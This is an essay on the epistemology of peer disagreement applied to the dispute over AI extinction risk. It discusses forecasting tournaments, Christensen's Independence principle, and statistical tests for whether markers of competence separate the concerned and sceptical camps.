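# Independent evidence of competence in the dispute over AI risk

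## What do the camps in the AI risk debate disagree about, and why does peerhood matter?

Some researchers and forecasters think that advanced artificial intelligence may well cause human extinction, or a catastrophe of comparable size, within this century. Others with seemingly equal credentials think the chance is close to nil. In May 2023 many of the best-known scientists in the field signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Equally prominent colleagues rejected the idea. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree so widely. Years of argument have changed few minds, and each side often explains this by doubting that the other is competent to judge.

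### The claim and the two camps

The best-known estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular dangers, and the others were superforecasters, people researchers had identified as highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions a year or two ahead. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

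In spring 2023 the institute brought together people who disagreed much more sharply, eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes their eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. The researchers asked them about "existential catastrophe", which covers both extinction and a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

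| Group | Event caused by AI by 2100 | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts | Extinction | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters | Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% |
| Concerned group, end of 2023 study | Existential catastrophe | 20% |
| Sceptical group, end of 2023 study | Existential catastrophe | 0.12% |

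For the last two rows, the organisers chose the sceptics from XPT participants who had put the risk of extinction below 1%, and the concerned group from people they expected to answer above 10%. This selection built in a wide gap, so we can infer little from the gap about how opinion is spread among experts at large.

The "concerned camp" consists of people who give a substantial probability to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, and the "sceptical camp" of people who give it a very low one. Many people fall between the two. Even in a study that recruited for disagreement, the highest sceptical estimate at the end was 2% and the lowest concerned one was 2.4%. Some sceptics are still worried, and one told the study's organisers, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The camps also differ from the XPT's two groups, because "expert" and "superforecaster" describe how someone got into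 the tournament, and both groups contained a spread of views.

The two camps largely agree that powerful AI is coming. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, the median answer was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The two groups also gave similar odds, 30% and 40%, that AI would cause at least one of a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. They disagreed more about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to warning signs.

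These differences reflected different starting points. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is sceptical for a different reason: he doubts that current methods will reach human-level AI soon. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that he calls the fear of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive". So the sceptical camp includes people who expect very capable machines this century and people who think the present approach will stall.

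### What one owes to a peer

Each side denies that the other is what philosophers call an *epistemic peer*, someone you should expect to be as likely as you to judge a given question correctly, setting aside your own view of the answer. Christensen, in *Disagreement as Evidence*, spells this out as rough equality in exposure to the evidence, intelligence and freedom from bias. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, adds that the two people's track records, if they have them, should be about equal too. Peerhood is relative to a particular question, so two people can be peers about chess but not about tax law.

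Christensen's standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends always tip 20% and split the total, and each works out the shares in their head. When they have disagreed in the past and checked with a calculator, each has been right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. Most people think that the friend who got $43 should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43, since her only reason to favour her own answer is that it is hers. *Conciliationism* is the view that many serious disagreements are like this one, so learning that a peer disagrees should usually make you much less confident.

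The opposing view, *steadfastness*, is that one may often keep one's confidence even though a peer disagrees. Its defenders change the example so that the first diner does the sum on paper, checks it by a second method, runs it through a reliable calculator several times and gets $43 each time. Her friend, who has also been writing and using a calculator, announces $45. Many people feel that she should barely lower her confidence in this case. Steadfast philosophers think that disputes in fields like philosophy resemble this second dinner more than the first.

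They also argue that if people had to move toward a peer's view whenever they disagreed, hardly anyone could hold a firm opinion on politics, economics or religion. They add that the same evidence may allow more than one reasonable response. Kelly imagines two people with identical evidence, one 70% confident and the other slightly less, who each already accepted that the other's figure was reasonable. It is hard to see why either should have to change their figure when they meet. Conciliationists can answer that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence, but that is a strong claim, and Kelly finds it less plausible the more finely confidence is measured. But a gap between 20% and 0.12% is much larger than the one in his example.

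In the 2023 study, the concerned camp's final median was 20% and the sceptical camp's was 0.12%. If the two camps treated each other as peers and took a plain average, they would meet at about 10%, which halves the concerned figure and multiplies the sceptical one by more than eighty. If each side instead shifted its odds by the same factor, about 14, they would meet at roughly 1.7%. Christensen warns against treating conciliation as mechanical averaging: a doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage, and learns that an equally good colleague independently reached 96%, should become *more* confident. But when estimates are this far apart, any rule that gives both sides real weight moves at least one of them a long way.

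Much therefore depends on whether the two camps are peers. A conciliationist who wants to stay at 20%, or at 0.12%, has to hold that the people in the other camp are not peers.

### How each side denies the other's standing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed many of the early arguments for AI risk, has explicitly denied that some people who disagree with him are his peers. In a 2026 comment, he recalled first meeting Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked in philanthropy and then founded a hedge fund. Aschenbrenner asked why Yudkowsky was not shifting his view at all towards that of the smart people who expected advanced AI to take longer. A common estimate at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was then around 2050. Yudkowsky replied that he "did not consider those people to be my epistemic peers". He wrote that Aschenbrenner gave him a look of contempt and walked off.

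This is one man's memory of a private conversation. The people criticised in it disagreed with him about dates and were not sceptics about the risk. Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 study, and its staff recommended people for the concerned group. The case shows that a leading member of the concerned camp will refuse peerhood even to people fairly close to his own position. He did not discuss confident sceptics there, but it would be odd if he rated them higher.

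The clearest denial of peerhood in the other direction came from LeCun, during an argument with Yudkowsky on Twitter in April 2023. LeCun wrote that an essential part of becoming a scientist is learning how not to delude yourself, and that you learn this by doing a PhD and "getting your publications to survive peer review". Yudkowsky is self-taught and has no doctorate, so the implication was clear. Readers quoted the remark in the comments on Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023), and one suggested more charitably that LeCun may have meant a doctorate is one way to learn the skill, not the only way. Even so, he was answering an argument about AI with a remark about his opponent's training. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he later spoke of people who are "in the business of being paranoid".

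Some of Mowshowitz's readers were no more generous to LeCun. One called him a troll. Others cited Upton Sinclair's line that people rarely grasp a point if they are paid to miss it, because LeCun then worked for Meta. LeCun has used the same argument against the other side. He told Axios that people should ignore the heads of AI companies when they warn of world-ending models, because they have a "vested interest" in making their products look powerful. He now chairs an AI company himself, which is trying to overcome the limits he sees in today's systems. Almost everyone prominent in this debate has money or reputation at stake, so pointing out a vested interest does little to show which camp is more credible.

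People treat whole groups the same way as individuals. Rosenberg and colleagues note that some readers of the XPT results suspected the superforecasters had never properly digested the case for AI risk, while others suspected the experts had spent too long among people who shared their outlook. There is some evidence for both suspicions. Field found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because sceptics have not done the reading, but it could equally be because people who are already worried are the ones who do it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts may have absorbed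 their estimates from friends, or people who take such risks seriously may seek each other out.

### What a neutral onlooker needs

Someone without a settled view, unlike the two diners, has no answer of her own to defend, so the dispute between conciliationists and steadfasters matters less to her. She needs to know how much weight each side's judgement deserves. A doctoral researcher on AI risk wrote in *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* that he could not work out who the "real experts" were. AI safety researchers had chosen the field because they worried about AI risk, and many other AI researchers had clearly not considered the arguments they dismissed. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 0.1% and 95% if human-level AI arrived within 10 to 40 years, and asked for reasons to defer to one set of experts over another.

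Such reasons are useless to him if they assume an answer to the dispute. "They cannot be competent, because they deny an obvious danger" will persuade only people who already see the danger, and "they cannot be competent, because they believe in science fiction" has the same fault. He can instead use a *marker*, an observable sign of competence, such as a forecasting record or a list of publications, that people can assess without first deciding who is right about the risk. Philosophers call this requirement independence. If a marker meets it, the side that does worse cannot simply complain that the test was biased.

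The obvious marker would be accuracy on the disputed question itself, and for any question with a known outcome there is a standard way to measure that. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, so lower is better. For example:

- A forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and 30% to one that does not, (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.
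- Her Brier score is the average, 0.065, while someone who said 50% both times would score 0.25.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes does not work for extinction. Nobody will know for decades whether it happens, and if it does, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity reaches 2100, the scores will barely distinguish the camps, because a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 and one of 0.38% scores about 0.00001, both close to a perfect 0. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". Anyone comparing the camps before the end of the century has to work with the proxies.

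Four kinds of evidence have some claim to independence. The first is a record of forecasts about *deep learning*, the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI, in which many-layered networks learn from data by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers. The XPT included short-range questions of this kind, partly so that its organisers could check whether accuracy on them correlated with any particular view of long-run risk.

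The second is what individuals predicted about *scaling*, which means improving such networks mainly by making them larger and training them on more data with more computing power. People disagreed about whether this would keep working, and people on both sides made public predictions. Past predictions can also be evidence against a person's competence. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* grants that Yudkowsky has probably thought about the topic more than anyone else, but points to a series of dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions he made.

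The third marker is publications, citations and prizes, and it is the closest to LeCun's own test. These are easy to count, but they measure skill at research, which may or may not help anyone foresee the consequences of that research.

The fourth is the ability to state the other side's view in terms its holders accept, or to predict their answers. Someone who cannot do either may have rejected a position that nobody holds.

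## When is evidence of competence independent of the dispute?

In the restaurant case, the diner who got $43 might argue that because the share is $43, her friend's answer of $45 is a mistake and can be ignored. This is bad reasoning even if the share really is $43. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011) proposed a principle called Independence to rule it out. Under this principle, when you decide whether to change your belief in light of another person's, you should assess how much weight theirs deserves "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind" your initial belief. Otherwise a layman could dismiss every expert in a field on the grounds that they were all wrong about the point at issue.

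The principle covers the steps of the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Suppose the diner worked out that each share came to $42.87 before rounding. She can't use that figure to dismiss her friend, because either of them may have made a mistake at that step. But if the friend accepts $42.87 and still insists on $45, the diner may use that figure against her. Christensen therefore suggests that people need to set aside only the disputed steps, though he calls this "a very rough pass".

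Facts about *how* someone reasoned can also count as independent evidence. In the second dinner, the diner checked her sum several times with a calculator, so she may keep her confidence in $43. Christensen's explanation is that two sober, sincere people who check that carefully almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened. She knows she isn't drunk or joking, but she can't be as sure about her friend. She could have worked out this argument before the bill arrived, so it doesn't depend on her arithmetic.

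Large groups can rarely use this argument against each other. Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, points out that you can vouch for your own state of mind but not for all your allies', and it is hard to believe that everyone on the other side is drunk or joking. This also applies to the two camps in the AI debate.

The principle doesn't strictly apply to the neutral onlooker, who has no initial belief to protect. But the reason for it still applies, because she has already taken a side if she uses one camp's reasoning to judge the other camp's competence.

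### Why the principle is hard to state

Christensen returned to the problem in *Formulating Independence* (2019). He imagines that a reliable source gives Alicia two facts about who was born in May. She correctly deduces a third and is 99% confident of it. Then she learns that someone has slipped her a drug that makes people get such deductions wrong 30% of the time while feeling clear-headed. Her confidence should drop to about 70%, even though her deduction was flawless. She may not argue that because the two facts prove her conclusion and she reached it, the drug had no effect on her.

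Christensen would have Alicia set aside the *direct bearing* of her evidence on the disputed claim, while keeping whatever the evidence shows about people's reliability. Setting aside the evidence entirely would exclude too much. Suppose you know that your friend is bad at sums with sevens in them, and tonight's bill has three sevens. That is a good reason to trust her answer less, but it relies on the digits on the bill, which are also the evidence you used for your own sum. Setting aside only Alicia's particular reasoning would not be enough, because the two facts would still prove the conclusion.

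Real controversies add another difficulty, because the relevant evidence can't be neatly separated out and set aside. In one of Christensen's examples, Dora thinks volcanoes killed the dinosaurs and Esa thinks a meteor did, and the evidence comes from geology, biology and astronomy. Christensen's solution is for Dora to treat herself as a measuring instrument. She ignores what the evidence directly supports and asks how likely the volcano theory is, given that someone with her training, abilities and circumstances arrived at it. For people who haven't yet formed a view, he substitutes an imagined thinker of similar reliability. The AI dispute is similar, since its evidence ranges from machine learning to the extinction of large mammals.

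He has no such solution for Isaac, who detests his country's president and is convinced that the man is a habitual liar. Isaac knows that his loathing may distort this judgement, but it may equally distort his estimates of his own reliability and that of the president's defenders. Someone who has spent a career warning about AI, or building it, has the same difficulty when she judges how reliable her opponents are.

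### Should we ever use disputed reasoning to discount someone?

Some philosophers think the Independence principle is false. In *From Independence to Conciliationism*, Lord (2013) asks you to imagine that you have moved into 10 Maple Street, where letters keep arriving for a former tenant, Adams. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes that Adams still lives there. You can obviously dismiss her belief on the same grounds that convinced you Adams had left: you live there, and the landlord told you who else does. A defender of Independence can reply that you are relying only on the fact that you have more evidence than Priscilla. Lord finds it bizarre that you could cite having more evidence but not the evidence itself.

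Lord then considers narrower versions of the principle. He thinks a version that covers only people with the same evidence still fails, because a philosophy lecturer can mark a student wrong by pointing to the sentence that shows what an author concluded. He admits that there are no uncontroversial counterexamples to a version that covers only full peers, but he still offers a counterexample. In his example, your flatmate Mark has signed the same lease and seen the same rooms as you, yet he still thinks Adams lives there. Lord says you can discount Mark's view on the evidence alone, without first finding out whether he is ill or drunk. Lord claims to have refuted only the attempt to derive conciliationism from a principle of this kind, not conciliationism itself.

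Lord's examples are persuasive partly because the evidence is so one-sided. Priscilla would presumably change her mind as soon as you told her about the lease, but the two camps in the 2023 study were still far apart after weeks of exchanging arguments. More importantly, Lord allows people to rely on their own reasons about the disputed question, which our onlooker doesn't yet have. Once she understands the arguments well enough to judge them herself, she will need markers less.

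Moon raises a different kind of counterexample in *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016). In a version that Christensen discusses, Cho, whom Boris knows to be reliable, tells him that Peggy is at the party. Cho adds that if Peggy is there, Quinn is unreliable about where she is. Quinn, a stranger to Boris, then says that Peggy isn't there, and Boris ignores him. Boris seems right to do so, even though he relies on the disputed belief that Peggy is at the party to discredit Quinn.

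Christensen replies that Boris doesn't need that belief. A source he knows to be good made a claim and warned him about a witness who might deny it, and beliefs formed in such circumstances are usually true. Moon would instead write exceptions into the principle. Christensen worries that one of these exceptions would let either of two equally good weather forecasters dismiss the other by saying "our data make rain very likely, so she must have misread them today". A forecaster who says this is begging the question, even though she hasn't assumed that it *will* rain.

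Trick questions are harder. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. You are about to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but you notice that the bat would then cost only 90 cents more, so the ball must cost 5 cents. Your friend says 10 cents. It seems fair to conclude that she fell for the trick you nearly fell for, even though you noticed the trick through the disputed reasoning itself. One could reply, in Christensen's spirit, that you are relying on a fact about your reasoning: you reached her answer first, checked it and gave it up, and people who check their answers usually improve them. I think this is only a partial reply, because you can't call 10 cents the trick answer unless you already believe that it is wrong.

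Each camp in the AI debate can explain how the other might have gone wrong. The concerned can say that sceptics too readily assumed the future will resemble the past, and sceptics can say that the concerned were too easily persuaded by a long chain of plausible steps. Either explanation accounts rather well for the other side's view if that view is mistaken, but doesn't show that it is. The onlooker needs separate evidence that people in one camp tend to make the error they are accused of, ideally on questions whose answers are known.

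### When nearly everything is in dispute

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends a strict form of conciliationism, on which you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. But he thinks people in bitter controversies often don't have to count each other as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion and asks whether Beth is as likely as she is to be right about it. She thinks Beth isn't, because she believes Beth is also wrong about whether humans have souls, about withholding treatment from some terminally ill infants, and about the place of rights in ethics.

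An obvious objection is that Ann has no right to assume she is correct about those other issues. Elga replies that if she sets aside the whole cluster, there may be no fact about what she then thinks of Beth. He compares this to asking someone's opinion of Jennifer Lopez. You can say what you think of her apart from what you have read in the tabloids, but not apart from the fact that the Earth exists, because you would have to set aside too much else with it. Ann may still admire Beth's mathematics or her taste in films, but she and Beth also disagree about which abilities go with good moral judgement.

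Christensen doubts that Ann would have no independent evidence of Beth's competence, since she still knows that Beth is human, intelligent, honest and familiar with certain arguments. He thinks the evidence weakens gradually as the dispute widens. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, adds that people who disagree about abortion usually agree about much else, such as the wrongness of slavery, which gives them grounds to respect each other's moral judgement. Elga himself accepts that when a disagreement is shallower, each side should give the other's view significant weight.

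The AI dispute seems to be one of the shallower ones, because the camps share many expectations about how capable AI will become and broadly agree on what counts as evidence. Christensen contrasts two public controversies, over creationism and over the minimum wage, and the AI dispute looks more like the second. Some creationists reject any scientific finding that conflicts with scripture, so a biologist has little common ground on which to assess them. Economists who disagree about the minimum wage accept the same empirical methods, and if they are evenly split, Christensen thinks he should become less confident in his own opinion.

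Even there, each side can find a reason to discount the other. Christensen imagines a liberal who says that well-off economists drift towards conclusions that suit the well-off, and a conservative who says that universities hire liberals. Neither argument assumes anything about the minimum wage, so both seem independent. But he warns that people probably overrate such arguments, because discrediting an opponent indirectly supports what they already believe. The same warning applies to the charges of vested interest that both AI camps make.

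### How can an outsider recognise an expert?

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, looks at a similar problem from the outsider's point of view. A *cognitive island* is a field in which you already have to be an expert to tell who the other experts are. It has no test of skill that outsiders can check, and no link to another field that has one. Axe-throwing isn't an island, because anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. Particle physics isn't one either. Most of us can't judge a paper in it, but nuclear engineers rely on its results, and we can all see that reactors work. Nguyen thinks morality and art are likely islands.

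On a cognitive island, where people have only their own judgement of the subject to help them choose advisers, someone with slightly bad judgement will choose slightly bad advisers, who will make her judgement worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. A newcomer to AI risk who chooses advisers by how sensible their conclusions sound to her is in danger of this, whichever side she initially leans towards.

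Nguyen allows for degrees of isolation, and calls a field a *cognitive swamp* if tests exist but are hard for outsiders to access, as in high finance before the mortgage crash. Judging the risk of an AI catastrophe is probably a swamp. Machine learning has plenty of visible tests, since everyone can see whether a system translates or writes working code. But these tests are less closely linked to judgments about catastrophe than reactors are to physics. Engineers couldn't build reactors without the physics, but they can build a good translation system without being right about extinction.

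Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other, and considers five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the two experts give, including how well each answers the other
- whether other experts agree with them
- what people who are qualified to assess experts say about them, including through degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
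- their track records

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends much the same checks to policy makers. Nguyen explains that Goldman considers track records the most promising of the five. Skill in debate, by comparison, is only loosely connected with being right.

In the AI debate, the other four are awkward to use. The arguments are technical, and good speakers defend both conclusions. Counting experts is misleading when many of them belong to the same social circle, as with the XPT experts who had attended effective altruist meetups. Universities certify that people can do machine learning research, but nobody certifies that they can foresee a catastrophe. And almost everyone has some interest. Of the four markers in this debate, forecasts about deep learning and predictions about scaling are track records, while publications and prizes are appraisals by other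 experts. The ability to state the other side's view isn't on Goldman's list, though it is related to how well an expert answers a rival's arguments.

### Do the four markers take sides?

The camps' disagreement about catastrophe is tied to at least four others:

- *The pace of progress*: how soon AI will match people at most kinds of work, and whether present methods can get it there.
- *Goal-directedness*: whether AI systems will pursue aims of their own over long periods.
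- *The difficulty of alignment*: how hard it is to give an AI the goals its developers intended.
- *Institutional response*: whether companies and governments would notice warning signs and act in time.

A marker of competence isn't independent if you have to take a side on one of the disputed questions to interpret it. Some popular tests fail for this reason. "She understands how hard alignment is" assumes that alignment is hard. "He has built real systems, so he knows they don't want anything" assumes that those systems aren't goal-directed.

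Forecasts about deep learning are more independent of the dispute, although they are about the pace of progress. If a forecasting question was precise, anyone can look up what happened. The camps could still argue about which questions to ask. Questions only about test scores might suit people who expect fast progress, while questions about profits or jobs might suit people who expect new technology to spread slowly. It helps to settle the questions before either side knows the answers.

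Individuals' past statements about scaling are harder to score, because they often made them in essays and interviews without giving probabilities. We can check a researcher's claim that larger language models would never solve school algebra problems. But to score a claim that they would never really *understand* algebra, we have to decide what understanding is, which reintroduces the disagreement about present methods. Critics can also choose which of an opponent's old remarks to cite.

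Publications and prizes are easy to count, but they depend on other people's judgement. Nguyen reports the philosopher Elijah Millgram's observation that even university departments often count a candidate's peer-reviewed papers instead of judging the work themselves, which leaves the judgement to reviewers in the candidate's subfield. If reviewers in machine learning think that worries about alignment are speculative, people who work on alignment will have fewer papers in the leading venues, and the count will partly reflect the dispute. If we count papers on AI safety instead, we favour people who entered that field because they were worried. Prizes for purely technical work are more independent of the dispute. LeCun's Turing Award was for helping to develop deep learning, and people can accept that he deserved it without taking a view on extinction.

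Concerned people have to judge whether a sceptic can state their view, and sceptics have to judge the reverse. The judges don't have to be right about AI, because they only have to say whether a text expresses what they think, and they are the authorities on that. They may still reject a fair summary because it leaves out a point that seems obvious to them, such as that capable systems will have goals. We can avoid this problem by asking people to predict the other camp's numerical answers, then comparing the predictions with the answers its members gave.

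When a marker of competence is further from the disputed issues, the two camps can agree more easily on its reading but may find it harder to agree that it matters. Both camps can accept the superforecasters' tournament scores, for example, because the scores don't depend on any view of how AI systems work. But a concerned person can reply that the tournament questions had little to do with an AI catastrophe. Ann has the same problem with Beth's taste in films.

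### Why resolved predictions are common ground

A forecast about AI progress can avoid some of this trade-off, because it is closely related to the dispute but eventually has an agreed answer. Suppose that in 2022 one forecaster gave a 70% chance, and another 10%, that an AI system would pass a particular mathematics test by the end of 2025. It would have been unfair in 2022 to call the second forecaster a poor judge on the grounds that progress was obviously going to be fast, because she disputed that claim, which is a premise of one common argument for concern.

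Now suppose that a system passed the test in 2024. The first forecaster's Brier score on this question is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and the second's is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. We can work this out without a view about catastrophe, or even about how fast progress will be from now on. Both forecasters can accept these scores, just as both diners accept the $42.87. The second forecaster can admit that she did badly and still think the risk is tiny, perhaps because she expects alignment to be easy.

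Cosker-Rowland describes how people use past predictions in this way to identify experts on the weather, and also reports an objection from the philosophers Jason Decker and Daniel Groll. Biologists and young-earth creationists disagree about who the experts on the age of the Earth are, and some creationists say that God planted the fossils as misleading evidence. If biologists needed a check that even these creationists would accept, they couldn't know that the Earth is old. So it would be a mistake to demand a marker that no one could possibly reject. For the AI debate, it is enough that both camps accept the results of well-worded questions, and there is little sign of anyone in either camp claiming that the test scores are fabricated.

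The wording of a prediction matters a lot, though. The camps may still disagree in 2031 about whether "AI will reason like a human by 2030" came true, in which case the prediction hasn't been settled.

The onlooker also risks counting the same result twice. If AI passes the mathematics test early, that is some evidence about both the pace of progress and who forecasts well, and she may use it for both. But suppose she raises her estimate of the risk because progress was fast, then raises it again out of respect for the concerned forecasters who predicted it. If their high estimates rested mainly on expecting fast progress, she has raised hers too far.

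People who agree on the scores can still disagree about whether they are a valid marker of competence on AI risk. A sceptic can accept that a concerned forecaster scored 0.09 and still deny that skill at predicting test results goes with skill at predicting extinction.

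## How can one tell whether a marker separates the camps?

A marker's *validity* is how strongly it correlates with accuracy on the disputed question itself. A sceptic who accepts a concerned forecaster's score but doubts that it matters is questioning the marker's validity. Even a perfectly valid marker gives an onlooker no reason to prefer either camp if both do equally well on it. There must also be a *camp difference*, meaning that the camps' averages are noticeably far apart compared with the spread within each camp. A marker with both properties has *discrimination*, so its results should shift one's view of which camp judges better.

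Self-rated expertise is probably not a valid marker of competence. The Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters, asked participants to rate their own expertise on the subject of each question from 1 to 5. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.00 between these ratings and accuracy, which means the two had no straight-line relationship. If one camp rated its own expertise on AI far higher than the other camp rated its own, an onlooker could ignore the difference.

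Reasoning puzzles could fail in the opposite way. People who solve more of them tend to forecast better, but both camps might solve the same number on average. The onlooker could then use the scores to choose advisers within a camp, but not to choose between the camps.

### What a single result is worth

A *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose Ana, a concerned researcher, does better on some marker than Ben, a sceptical one. If this would happen 60% of the time when Ana is the better judge of AI risk, and 40% of the time when Ben is, the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5.

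The onlooker multiplies her earlier odds that Ana is the better judge by this ratio. If she thought Ana and Ben equally likely to be the better judge, she should now give Ana odds of 1.5 to 1, a 60% chance. If she favoured Ben by 3 to 1, she should now favour him by only 2 to 1. When a marker has no validity, Ana's lead is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

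The ratio depends on the correlation, *r*, between the marker and skill on the disputed question. Assume that the two are jointly normal, which roughly means that both follow bell curves and that the relationship between them is a straight line. Then the person who does better on the marker is also better on the disputed question with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

To see why, let X be Ana's lead on the marker, measured in units of that lead's standard deviation. Her lead in skill, rescaled the same way, is *r*X + √(1 − *r*²)Y, where Y covers everything about skill that the marker misses. Pairs (X, Y) scatter evenly in all directions around zero, so the chance of landing in a wedge is proportional to its angle. Ana leads on both the marker and skill in a wedge of angle π/2 + arcsin(*r*), out of a full circle of 2π. Ben leads on both in a wedge of the same size, and adding the two chances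 gives the formula.

| Correlation between marker and disputed skill | Chance that the better scorer is the better judge | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 2.95 |

These ratios are small. A correlation of 0.3 is respectable in psychology, yet someone who uses such a marker to choose between two people will pick the worse judge two times in five. The formula ignores how far apart the two people score. If Ana is two standard deviations ahead of Ben on this marker, the chance that she is the better judge rises to about 67%.

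### From two people to two camps

If the camps' averages on a marker differ by *d* standard deviations and the marker's correlation with the disputed skill is *r*, the expected difference in skill is *r* times *d* standard deviations. For example, if the camps differ by half a standard deviation on the marker and the correlation is 0.3, one camp should be ahead in skill by 0.15 standard deviations. The camps would then overlap almost completely in skill. A random member of the more skilled camp would be a better judge than a random member of the other about 54% of the time.

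This calculation assumes that people with the same marker score are equally skilled on average, whichever camp they belong to. That could easily be false. People in one camp may have spent much longer on the arguments, or may be more reluctant to contradict their friends, and either difference could outweigh a lead of 0.15.

### How many questions does it take?

The onlooker also has to measure the marker, and forecasting records are noisy. Events to which a good forecaster gives 20% should still happen about one time in five. Suppose Ana's Brier score would be better than Ben's by 0.02 over a very long run of questions. How many questions would it take to detect that difference?

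Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends scoring both sides on the same questions and taking the difference on each. (He was writing about language models, but the statistics are the same for people.) This removes much of the noise, because both forecasters usually do badly on the same hard questions. The number of independent questions needed is then about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *g*²,

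where *g* is the true gap and *s* is the standard deviation of the per-question differences. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a gap between two equal forecasters to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. If *s* is 0.15, a gap of 0.02 takes about 440 questions. Halving the gap would quadruple the number.

The value of 0.15 is an assumption, but we can check it against real data. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) had AI systems forecast 1,417 events from late 2025. The best of four agents, using Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.131, and another, using GPT-5.4, scored 0.151. The published margins of error imply an *s* of 0.16 to 0.20 when the best agent is compared with the other three, and about 0.13 for two versions of the same model. At those values, detecting a gap of 0.02 would take 330 to 780 questions.

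Tournaments on AI risk have offered far fewer resolved questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the XPT's participants on 38, enough to reliably detect only score gaps of about 0.07 or more. The best and worst of the four AI agents scored only 0.033 apart. If two forecasters really differed by 0.02, a comparison on 38 questions would detect the difference about one time in eight.

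Group averages are less noisy. When Liptay and colleagues compared their own best system with the average of the four agents, the implied *s* was only about 0.09, so 38 questions are enough to detect a gap of 0.04. But the gap between these two pooled forecasts was also smaller, at 0.007.

People who run tournaments often give lower numbers. In the newsletter post *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a participant in the Good Judgment Project writes that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. That fits the calculation above if the top forecasters are well ahead of the rest, since 100 questions are enough to detect a gap of about 0.04, but not smaller ones. In the simulation in *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a test on 100 questions missed even a fairly large difference in skill more than half the time.

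Luck also distorts the choice of whom to compare. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) points out that the winner of a large tournament is less likely than one would think to be among its best forecasters, because one of the many good but unexceptional contestants will often win through a lucky run. The same thing can happen when people look back over a decade of statements about AI and pick the person in their camp with the most striking record.

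### Why twenty AI questions may count as three

All these numbers hold only if the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. Suppose a 2022 tournament asked whether AI systems would pass twenty tests in subjects such as mathematics, programming and law by 2025. Most of the answers would depend on how fast language models improved. A forecaster who expected fast progress would do well or badly on nearly all twenty, depending on whether she was right about that.

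If the per-question differences between two forecasters have an average correlation of *c* with each other, then *n* questions are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty questions are equivalent to about three. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/*c*, which here is 3.3, far below 440.

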